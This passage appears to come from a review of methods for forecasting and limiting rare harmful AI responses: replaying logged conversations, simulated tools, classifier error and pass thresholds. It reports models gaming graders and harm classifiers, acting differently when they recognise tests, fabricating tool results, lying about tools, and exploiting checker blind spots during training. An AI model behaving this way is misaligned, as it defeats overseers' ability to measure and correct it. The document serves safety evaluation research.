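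r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ]

The first bracket is the effect of the prompts and the second is the effect of the environment. If one doubles the rate and the other halves it, the two effects cancel and the forecast is exactly right by chance.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error among the 20 types would have been a factor of about 2.5. Some of that may be sampling noise. A type flagged twice per 100,000 responses produces about four flags in a sample of 200,000, and two such samples will differ by a factor of 2.5 or more about one time in five even if nothing has changed.

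Calculator hacking shows how badly the environment can distort a forecast. GPT-5.4's real rate of 35.2 per 100,000 was 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Chance can't explain the gap, because the forecast is equivalent to about three flags in 200,000 responses, and the exact 95% interval for three flags has an upper limit of 4.4 per 100,000. If the change in prompts accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, the environment accounts for a factor of at least 8.

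Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that their sampling pipeline differed from the one that serves real users, and they have since fixed this. Privacy protection can also make the replay less realistic. OpenAI thinks that removing identifying details from the conversations may have caused responses to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts, and that it may have affected GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differently.

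Making the environment more realistic doesn't improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at the model's release, estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. After the team improved the simulation, it forecast 36.5 per 100,000. The real rate was 63.4, so the original forecast was closer.

### Comparing one simulation with another

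If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the ratio of their simulated rates is still correct. OpenAI therefore replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with both GPT-5.5 and the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported the predicted change between them.

The published rates for GPT-5.4 show how much this can help. The simulation estimated a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, whose real rate was 56.0. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, which is 3% lower. Reducing GPT-5.2's real rate by the same proportion gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, closer to the actual 63.4 than the unadjusted 36.5. Across the nine types of disallowed content with published figures, this adjustment reduces the median error from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.25. However, it improves four forecasts and worsens four, so nine types are too few to show that it works reliably.

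The adjustment fails when the environment affects the two models differently. For example, an unrealistic simulated browser may change the behavior of a model that uses the browser constantly, but it will have little effect on one that seldom uses it.

A developer can also test the environment before the next release by replaying a model on its own conversations. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 in its rebuilt simulation, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. The errors for disallowed content were mostly consistent with noise, but several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. No calculator hacking appeared in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Given the earlier failure, that result is reassuring only if the same simulation reproduces calculator hacking in a model known to do it.

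### Changes over time

A model's flag rate also changes from week to week while it is in use. Williams and colleagues compared these changes with the changes from one deployment to the next. For the typical type of misbehaviour, the flag rate varied more within a deployment than between deployments. Above the 75th percentile, it varied more between deployments, so the largest changes came with new models.

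The variation within a deployment may come from changes in the mix of prompts, but OpenAI also updated the models' system prompts (the standing instructions they receive) during the period. Weekly figures are also noisy. The sample for GPT-5.2 contains about 200,000 conversations from a little over seven weeks. If the weekly rates came from that sample, a harm with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would produce only one or two flags a week.

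Williams and colleagues suggest sampling prefixes from the most recent traffic. Their prefixes for the GPT-5.4 forecast dated from 11 December to 31 January, and they measured the outcomes from 12 to 26 March. The forecast therefore used some conversations from the Christmas holidays to predict behaviour in the middle of a school term. But a short recent window contains fewer conversations and may miss seasonal uses that a longer one would include.

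### Traffic missing from the logs

The study excluded traffic from OpenAI employees and from Codex, the company's coding agent, as well as Temporary Chats, business accounts and the other categories described earlier. These exclusions matter if the missing traffic has a different harm rate from the traffic studied. People may well prefer Temporary Chats for sensitive subjects, and business users may rarely raise such subjects.

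The check after release can't reveal this bias, because it leaves out the same traffic. Suppose 30% of traffic is missing from the logs and has a harm rate of 60 per 100,000, while the rest has a rate of 20. The overall rate is then 32. A forecast of 20 will match the rate the developer measures in the filtered traffic, but it is more than a third too low for the whole service.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rates also describe the model without the product's other safeguards, some of which stop a response before the user sees it. OpenAI expects users to experience lower rates.

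### How users react

A replay regenerates only one response, so it can't show how the user would have replied to it. Suppose one in 100 responses belongs to a conversation with a vulnerable user, and all the harm occurs in those conversations. If a new model is as likely as the old one to cause harm on each prefix, but is so engaging that these users stay twice as long, the harm rate nearly doubles, while a replay on the old prefixes would predict no change.

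Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations captures some of this effect, because those prefixes contain its earlier replies and what users wrote back. The factor of 2.5 for the change in prompts therefore includes both users' reactions and changes in what they asked about. One would expect these reactions to matter most for emotional reliance. Its real rate was three times the forecast, so even for this type the change in prompts can't explain the whole error.

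This evidence covers only the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release. Users who slowly come to trust a model, or learn which requests it will fulfill, may behave differently after six months.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't replay OpenAI's private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations with identifying details removed.

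Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimates differed from the real flag rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, so an estimate of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate of about 4 or 24. Estimates from recent private conversations differed by a factor of 1.75. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate for a given type of flagged response 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

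*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models by adding GPT-5 and the older o3. Given WildChat prompts, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about its real rate, although the models in the original conversations did not do this. Across all types and models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

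The estimates were much worse for the six types of misaligned behaviour most closely connected to tool use and long tasks, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors for these types were about 37 times as large as for the others. They also give an average error factor of 3.6 for all eight types, including these six. Since no error factor can be below 1, the average for the six can be at most about 4.5, so the 37-fold difference must depend heavily on a few extreme errors or on a different kind of average.

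It is not surprising that WildChat does badly here, since a model can misreport a long coding task only if a user has given it one. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

Auditors also lose access to the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's judge reads when it looks for misaligned behaviour. To imitate an outside audit, both studies repeated the test with the reasoning hidden from the judge:

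| Study | Models | Average error with reasoning | Average error without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 3 | 2.5 times | 3.1 times |
| Sheahan and Carroll | 5 | 3.6 times | 4.0 times |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute differences between their figures and the paper's to the additional models. In the three-model study, the average loss of accuracy was not statistically significant, but the loss varied widely between types. For concealed uncertainty, hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error. OpenAI's definition of fabricated facts requires the model's reasoning to indicate that the information is untrue, so an outsider can't apply it.

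Logged conversations let auditors test models from different companies on the same ordinary prompts. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

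This agreement is less impressive if newer models simply score better on both tests, because any two measures that followed release dates would also agree. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality and safety instead of the serious misconduct that Petri targets. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing that judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

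WildChat is therefore good enough for a rough comparison of models in ordinary chat, but an average error of 2.44 is too large to tell whether a model with an estimated rate of 10 per 100,000 meets a limit of 15. Auditors also can't work out how large the error is for another company's model unless that company compares the estimates with its private data.

### Simulating the tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce when the model is an agent that edits files, runs programs and sends requests over a network. Running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the evaluator is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate each tool's responses.

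They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 repeated it with simulated tools. The simulator had access to the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same command. It could also run commands safely in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, search past tool responses, and read from network services without changing anything.

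To measure realism, the team showed another model, the judge, a real ending and a simulated ending to the same task in random order, and asked it to identify the real one. Without the extra help, the simulated ending passed as real 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In later tests of the same kind, the rate was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and, as OpenAI reports, 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These tests used a newer model as the judge, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean the simulator had become worse.

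A score of 50% means only that this judge could not tell the endings apart. The simulation may still be inaccurate in the rare situations that cause misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned actions. If the simulator left out a failure that occurs in one task in 1,000, the judge's score would barely change, but the forecast could miss much of the harm. Access to the original session helps to reproduce such failures, but it helps less when the new model takes different steps in the task.

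When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks with simulated tools, the rates of misbehaviour in each category were close to those in real use ("just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words). This is more direct, and better, evidence for the forecasts than the realism score, but it comes from OpenAI's own staff and from tasks for which the team could recover the code. OpenAI also warns that its internal results don't directly measure the safety of external use.

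### Does the model recognise the replay as a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues had separate instances of GPT-5.2 classify GPT-5.2's conversations as real use or tests. These instances classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional evaluations. The conventional evaluations were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question. Many of the real conversations classified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

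The team also searched the model's reasoning for metagaming, which means thinking about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones. In conventional tests the rate ranged from 0.84% to 76%. One participant in a discussion of the forum version of the study by Williams and colleagues suggested that test awareness is less common in the simulation because real use has more tool errors and other surprises, which make the model suspicious.

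In these tests GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but a new model continuing an old model's conversation might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. The newest evidence, from the replay of internal coding tasks described earlier, also gives some reason for concern. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

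Astra may simply be more suspicious than the models that produced the original traffic. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming in real use and simulation. When it excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

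### New abilities and deliberate attackers

Old prompts contain only requests that people thought worth making to the old model. If a new model can manage a bank account and the old one couldn't, the logs will contain few requests to move money. Suppose such requests grow to 2% of traffic and the model makes a harmful transfer in one in 1,000 of them. That adds 2 harmful responses per 100,000, and replaying the old prompts would not have predicted them. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the method can handle a sudden change in what models can do. All their forecasts were for successive models in one family.

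Attackers are a harder problem because they change their prompts when a model refuses. People developed the logged attacks against the old model, and the new model may resist all of them but be vulnerable to one nobody has tried. Suppose attacks make up one prompt in 100,000 and succeed 1% of the time. They add 0.01 harmful responses per 100,000 prompts. If someone publishes a method that works 80% of the time and attacks rise to one prompt in 1,000, they add 80 per 100,000. A larger sample of the old logs would not have improved the forecast, so developers still need people to attack the model before release.

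### Comparisons after release

Developers could answer much of the question by repeating the GPT-5.4 decomposition for every release and publishing the number of flags each rate is based on. For each harm type, they would report the forecast rate, the rate from a replay on the new model's own prompts, and the rate in real use. Measuring the last two again after six months would show whether the prompts keep changing as users get used to the model.

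Seasonal changes and users' reactions are harder to separate, because both can change the prompts sent after the release. A developer could keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old model for a few weeks and give the new one to the rest. Both groups would have the same news and school holidays, so apart from noise, any difference between their prompts would come from the models. The developer could then replay the new model on prefixes from each group. For rare harms, this requires as much data as comparing two models. Distinguishing a rate of 10 per 100,000 from one of 15 per 100,000 would take about 780,000 prefixes from each group.

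The developer could check for new uses by measuring how much of the real traffic has no close match in the old logs and reporting a separate flag rate for it. It could check the exclusions by running the same judge on traffic that the simulation left out for technical reasons, such as conversations with attached files. It still could not check conversations from users who have not agreed to this use of their data, so it would have to report what share of the traffic those conversations make up.

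## How measurement error changes what a harm limit permits

Developers can automatically count flagged responses but not harmful ones, so they usually apply a harm limit to the flag rate. A limit of 20 per 100,000 could therefore allow 50 harmful responses per 100,000, or reject a model that never causes harm, even if the classifier's error rates never changed and future traffic matched the logs.

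### How much harm a limit on flags allows

The flag rate is F = (1 − Sp) + J × H, where Sp is specificity, J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and H is the harm rate. A model meets a limit τ on flags if F is at most τ. Solving for H gives the highest harm rate that can pass:

H_max = ( τ − (1 − Sp) ) / J

False flags count toward the limit and make it stricter, while missed harm makes it looser. For a limit of 20 per 100,000, the permitted harm rates are as follows.

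| Specificity | False flags per 100,000 | Harm permitted, sensitivity 0.8 | Harm permitted, sensitivity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.9999 | 10 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0.9998 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9995 | 50 | No model passes | No model passes |

The last row uses the running example's specificity, at which false flags alone exceed the limit. In the first row every flag is correct, yet the permitted harm rate is still higher than the limit. The permitted rate is 20 only when the two kinds of error cancel, for example at a specificity of 0.9999 and a sensitivity of 0.5.

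A developer who knows the error rates can convert a limit on harm into a limit on flags. In the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.8, a model that causes harm at the limit of 20 per 100,000 has a flag rate of 66 per 100,000, so that should be the limit on flags. This limit is right only for those error rates, which can differ between models. If specificity is 0.9997 on a new model's responses, the same limit on flags permits a harm rate of 45 per 100,000. If sensitivity falls to 0.56 instead, it permits 29. If specificity falls to 0.9993 instead, a harmless model exceeds the limit on flags.

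### Adding sampling error

With 100,000 responses, requiring the exact 95% upper bound on the flag rate to be within 20 per 100,000 allows at most 12 flags, as calculated earlier. This rule limits the flag rate, which can differ from the harm rate when the classifier makes errors. Suppose the classifier raises no false flags but has a sensitivity of 0.4. A model with a harm rate of 30 per 100,000 has a flag rate of 12 per 100,000, so it passes 58% of the time despite causing 50% more harm than the limit is meant to allow.

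Collecting more data can make the test more likely to pass a model that exceeds the harm limit. With the same classifier, a model with a harm rate of 45 has a flag rate of 18. It passes about 9% of the time with 100,000 responses and more than 99% of the time with 10 million. Its flag rate is below 20, and it usually fails with the smaller sample only because the estimate is too imprecise to show this.

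### Choosing among candidates

Sampling error is more likely to let a model over the limit pass when a developer tests many models and releases one that passes. Suppose 20 models each have a true rate of 25 per 100,000, the limit is 20 per 100,000, and the classifier is perfect. If a model passes with 20 flags or fewer in 100,000 responses, each has a 19% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 98%. Requiring 12 flags or fewer cuts that chance to about 6%.

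However, the 12-flag rule is designed for a single test. If the true rates of all 20 models are barely above the limit, each has a 4% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 55%. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer can test each model at the 0.25% level (5% divided by 20), which permits at most 8 flags per model.

A less demanding solution is to choose the model on one set of prompts and test it on another. Among 20 models with a true rate of 25 flags, the lowest count will typically be about 16, mostly through luck. On fresh prompts, the model with that count will average 25 flags and have a 0.3% chance of passing the 12-flag test. Because only one model takes the final test, it can use the whole 5% allowance. The test prompts must also be new to the rest of the project. If the developer has used them to train the model or adjust the classifier's threshold,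 good results on them may not carry over to other prompts.

A developer whose model fails will probably retrain it and try again, and each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, even on fresh prompts. One way to limit the total chance of a lucky pass is to allow 2.5% on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half as much each time after that. The sum never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are. For a limit of 20 per 100,000, a model could pass with at most 11 flags on the first attempt, 10 on the second and 9 on the third.

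A joint claim that all 20 harm types are below their limits also needs a divided allowance, but equal shares aren't always best. Suppose the limit for self-harm is 5 per 100,000. A model exactly at that limit has a 0.67% chance of showing no flags in 100,000 responses, so with an equal share of 0.25%, even a model with no flags can't pass. If the developer instead gives self-harm 1% and each of the other 19 types 0.21%, a model with no self-harm flags passes the self-harm limit. A harassment limit of 50 per 100,000 allows 30 flags under either division, so the change doesn't make it harder to pass.

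### A pass threshold that allows for classifier errors

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine the converted limit with a margin that covers uncertainty about the classifier. People label a small calibration set, and an LLM judge labels both that set and a much larger one. The developer estimates sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set, computes the converted limit τ′ = (1 − Sp) + Jτ, and accepts the model if the judge's flag rate on the large set is below

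c = τ′ − 1.645 × √[ τ′(1 − τ′)/n + τ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − τ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ]

Here Se is sensitivity, n is the number of responses in the large set, m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the calibration set, and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of passing a model at the limit. The three terms account for error in the flag rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, as in the Rogan–Gladen interval.

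The method works best when failures are common. Suppose the limit is 25%, the true failure rate is 15%, and the judge has 95% sensitivity and specificity. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the converted limit is 27.5% and the pass threshold is 23.7%. By the formulas of Feng and colleagues, the model passes about 99% of the time, compared with 79% if the developer uses only the human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were 85%, the model would pass only about 59% of the time, so the human labels alone would be a better test.

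When harm is rare, the margin can be so large that even a model that never does harm would usually fail. In the running example, with 100,000 responses and a calibration set of 50,000 harmless and 100 harmful responses, the converted limit is 66 per 100,000 and the threshold is about 45. A model that never did harm would get about 50 flags, so it would pass only about 30% of the time.

Feng and colleagues also derive when their test beats human labels alone, assuming that the calibration set is a random sample. In the running example, it never does for a model within the limit. Even a judge with no false flags would need a sensitivity above 0.8 if the model's harm rate is half the limit, and above 0.9 if it is a third of the limit. Testing a safer model requires a better judge because a random calibration set will contain fewer harmful responses from which to estimate sensitivity.

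Their theorem bounds the chance of accepting a model at the limit at 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow, but it doesn't give the size of that term. The 5% also holds only as an average over calibration sets. In the running example, a set of 50,000 harmless responses contains 25 false flags on average, but about 3% of such sets contain 35 or more. With 35, the threshold rises to 61 per 100,000, and a model exactly at the limit passes 29% of the time. If the developer reuses that set, every later model gets the same advantage.

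The new test kept false passes to about 5% in experiments on two collections of offensive comments and on responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. When the judge was accurate, the test clearly outperformed one that used human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still, but Feng and colleagues prefer their method because it shows which kind of error the judge makes. A version given the judge's true error rates outperformed every practical method, which shows how much performance is lost to uncertainty about those rates.

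They acknowledge that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest that exact bounds might improve on them. They also warn that choosing a judge on the calibration set invalidates the test's 5% significance level unless the developer corrects for the number of judges tried. The test assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both sets, which a larger sample can't guarantee.

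### Errors in the multiplier

In constrained training, the estimated harm rate also determines the multiplier λ, the penalty for each unit of harm. Suppose again that λ starts at 1 and rises by 0.02 for each harmful response per 100,000 that the estimate is above the limit, or falls by 0.02 for each one below it. With a limit of 20 per 100,000 and a batch of 1,024 responses, a batch with no harmful responses lowers λ by 0.4, and a batch with one raises it by 1.55. If the true rate is exactly 20 per 100,000, the changes average zero, but one harmful response in the first batch still raises λ from 1 to 2.55.

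Since the multiplier λ can't fall below zero, some downward changes have no effect. This raises the average value of λ, so noisy updates tend to make training somewhat stricter than the limit requires. A smaller step size reduces the noise in λ, but it also makes λ respond more slowly when the model really does become more harmful.

A penalty that responds too slowly can also cause violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that the usual update reacts only to the running total of past errors, so it keeps raising the penalty until the violation ends, then overshoots, and the resulting oscillation causes new violations. Their controller adds terms that respond to the current violation and to how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises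 this controller by also estimating outside disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulated environments. For rare harms, the rate-of-change term could make control worse, because the difference between two noisy batches is noisier than either one.

A constant bias in the classifier doesn't average out. Training settles where the measured rate equals the limit, so with a sensitivity of 0.4 and no false flags, the true rate settles at 50 instead of the limit of 20. With a specificity of 0.9995, even a harmless model is flagged at a rate 30 above the limit, so λ rises by about 0.6 per update. The model can then lower the penalty only by avoiding harmless material that triggers false flags, such as crime fiction.

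Noise can also become bias when training selects the responses with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose ten responses have the same true cost, and the cost model's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 too low on average. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated costs with averages over 1,000 runs in simulated control tasks and found that two established methods consistently underestimated costs. The paper's remedy adds an extra cost to situations that resemble earlier unsafe ones. The paper did not test language models, but a cost model that scores responses can underestimate costs in the same way.

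A limit that is too strict also makes the model less helpful, and the multiplier λ measures the loss. In their work on Lagrangian reward augmentation, Chittepu and colleagues call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness". Near the best policy, lowering the limit by a small Δ reduces the highest achievable score by about λΔ, where the score is the reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For Llama-3.2-3B, the best λ was 0.6, so a limit that was one point too strict would lower the score by about 0.6. The model exceeded the limit when λ was smaller and gave up helpfulness unnecessarily when λ was larger.

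They also prove a bound on the error in λ when the developer estimates it from N prompts with K responses each. The bound is valid but far too loose to use. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 2, and the weight on staying near the starting model is 1, the term that depends on K is about 82,000/√K. Reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly 700 billion responses per prompt. More practically, they suggest resampling the calibration prompts many times and using a high value from the resulting range of λ, but they offer no guarantee for this method.

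Measuring how much helpfulness is lost to a harm limit requires an evaluator that can separate harm from unhelpfulness. GPT-4o mini's ratings of both hardly changed when Chittepu and colleagues varied λ when choosing among complete responses. Its two ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for separate reward and cost models, so it seems to have judged mainly overall quality.

### Training that exploits the classifier's mistakes

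Training a model against a classifier can lower the classifier's sensitivity. Suppose a model starts with 100 harmful responses per 100,000, of which the classifier catches 80, and training cuts the caught responses to 8. If the missed responses fall from 20 to 10, the harm rate is 18 per 100,000 and sensitivity is 44%. If the missed responses instead double to 40, the harm rate is 48 per 100,000 and sensitivity is 17%. With no false flags, both models have a flag rate of 8 per 100,000 and would usually pass the 12-flag test, though the second causes almost three times as much harm as the first.

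Whether a model learns to exploit such errors during training depends on their pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic, using a checker to which they had added known errors. Random errors mostly slowed learning, which agrees with earlier theory that training can succeed whenever J is above zero. The damage was lasting when the checker consistently accepted certain wrong answers, which is equivalent to missing a certain kind of harm. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome.

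Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jev-as-a-Reward* using Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On a set of responses labelled by people, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one, so missed harm was the only kind of confident error that training could exploit. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmful prompts, rewarding responses to which Jev gave a low probability of harm, and used another classifier, Qwen3Guard, to estimate how much harm Jev missed.

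Missed harm decreased in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. But in most runs the harm that Jev caught fell faster, so missed harm made up a larger share of the remaining harm. This matches the first case in the example above, where the model becomes safer while the classifier's sensitivity falls.

When the reward was 1 for a response that Jev passed and 0 for one it flagged, however, missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. The share of HarmBench requests that the model answered harmfully still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have seen an improvement. One possible reason for the rise in missed harm is that the training method compares eight responses to the same prompt and gets no training signal if their rewards are all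 equal. The rewards were all equal for 92% of harmful prompts with the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was a probability. This is another reason to train on graded scores and keep yes-or-no counts for the final test.

Human reviewers found much less missed harm than the automatic estimates implied. They judged only 13.3% of the responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged to be harmful, and the reviewers often disagreed with each other. They reviewed only two runs, both with the probability reward, so the evidence for the increase under the yes-or-no reward comes only from Qwen3Guard and a second automatic judge. The main comparison included only two runs per model for each reward.

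The same pressure can arise without training. Some systems sample N candidate responses, discard those that a filter flags, and return the one with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that this can make harm that the filter misses far more common. If 1% of candidates are harmful, pass the filter, and get a higher reward than any harmless response could, the system returns a harmful response at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates and at least 99% of the time with 500.

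In the running example, the classifier misses 4 harmful responses per 100,000. If missed responses always scored highest and every prompt carried the same risk, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidates could raise the rate to about 400 per 100,000, and the filter would flag none of them. If all the missed harm came from one prompt in 1,000, each with a 4% chance of producing it, the rate would rise only to 98 per 100,000, because those prompts make up only 100 in every 100,000.

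Wachi and colleagues prove that keeping the final choice close to the filter's original output limits this increase, however many candidates there are. Their bound is weak for rare harms. Even when the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the two distributions, is only 0.01, the bound allows missed harm to rise from 4 to 67 per 100,000. Staying close to the filter's output also can't remove harm that the filter has already let through.

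Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training a model to avoid a filter pushes its responses towards the filter's threshold, where classification is least reliable. They instead reward responses for scoring far from the threshold on either side, because the filter will block the clearly harmful ones. GPT-4.1 gave the filtered output of four models lower average harmfulness scores when they were trained this way, for example 0.04 instead of 0.19 for Qwen2.5-7B. The method suits a product that always uses the filter, but it could raise the flag rate of the model's unfiltered responses. It also would not prevent errors like Jev's confident misses, which are already far from the threshold.

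Developers need evidence from outside the training classifier to detect this kind of exploitation. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found a large gap between estimated and true error that measurements made with the same checker could not reveal. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) used two other judges to evaluate models trained against Qwen3Guard. Other judges help only if their mistakes differ from the training classifier's. Of ten responses that Jev had confidently passed and people had labelled harmful, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one.

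Rephrasing responses is another useful check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that rephrasing a model's answers erased 43% of the reward it had gained from training against an automatic grader of reasoning steps. If the classifier flagged many more responses after rephrasing, that would suggest the model had learned wording that the classifier tends to miss. To measure sensitivity, people still have to label the trained model's unflagged responses, because labels from before training cover a different mix of harms.

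### Building a total margin

A confidence bound on the flag rate accounts for chance in sampling prompts and responses, and one that includes calibration error also accounts for chance in choosing which responses people label. Neither accounts for classifier errors that change after calibration, mistaken human labels, or a change in traffic. For example, Chittepu and colleagues note that users may reword harmful requests to evade detection, which would weaken HC-RLHF's guarantee.

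A developer can make a separate allowance for each of these problems. Suppose the limit is 20 harmful responses per 100,000, and the classifier flags 540 of a million fresh responses. People read all 540 and confirm that 40 are harmful, which removes the false flags. In a calibration set, the classifier caught 160 of 200 harmful responses, a sensitivity of 0.80. The table adds one allowance at a time.

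| Allowance | Calculation | Upper estimate of harm per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 / 0.80 | 5.0 |
| Luck in the number of confirmed flags | 40 becomes 54.5 | 6.8 |
| Luck in the sensitivity estimate | 0.80 becomes 0.738 | 7.4 |
| Sensitivity 30% lower on the new model | Divide by 0.7 | 10.5 |
| More harmful prompts after release | Multiply by 2.5 | 26.4 |

The first two allowances use exact bounds at the 97.5% level, so by the union bound both hold with 95% confidence. The other two are assumptions with no stated probability. The 30% loss of sensitivity is about the size of the drop from 0.80 to 0.56, and the factor of 2.5 is the largest effect of changed prompts in OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4. More responses and labels would shrink the first two allowances, but the last two would still together multiply the estimate by 3.6.

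Multiplying the allowances assumes that every error is as large as its allowance at the same time. If the errors are independent and each allowance is about equally cautious, the developer can instead take the logarithm of each factor, add the squares, take the square root, and exponentiate the result. That gives a combined factor of 2.8 and an upper estimate of 14 per 100,000, which is within the limit. The same data therefore passes or fails depending on how the developer combines the allowances.

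The assumption that these errors are independent is hard to defend. A new model that writes in a different style may attract different requests and be harder for the classifier to judge. Training that exploits the classifier also lowers its sensitivity on the model being tested. Without evidence of independence, the cautious choice is to multiply the allowances, even though that rejects a model whose estimated harm rate is a quarter of the limit.
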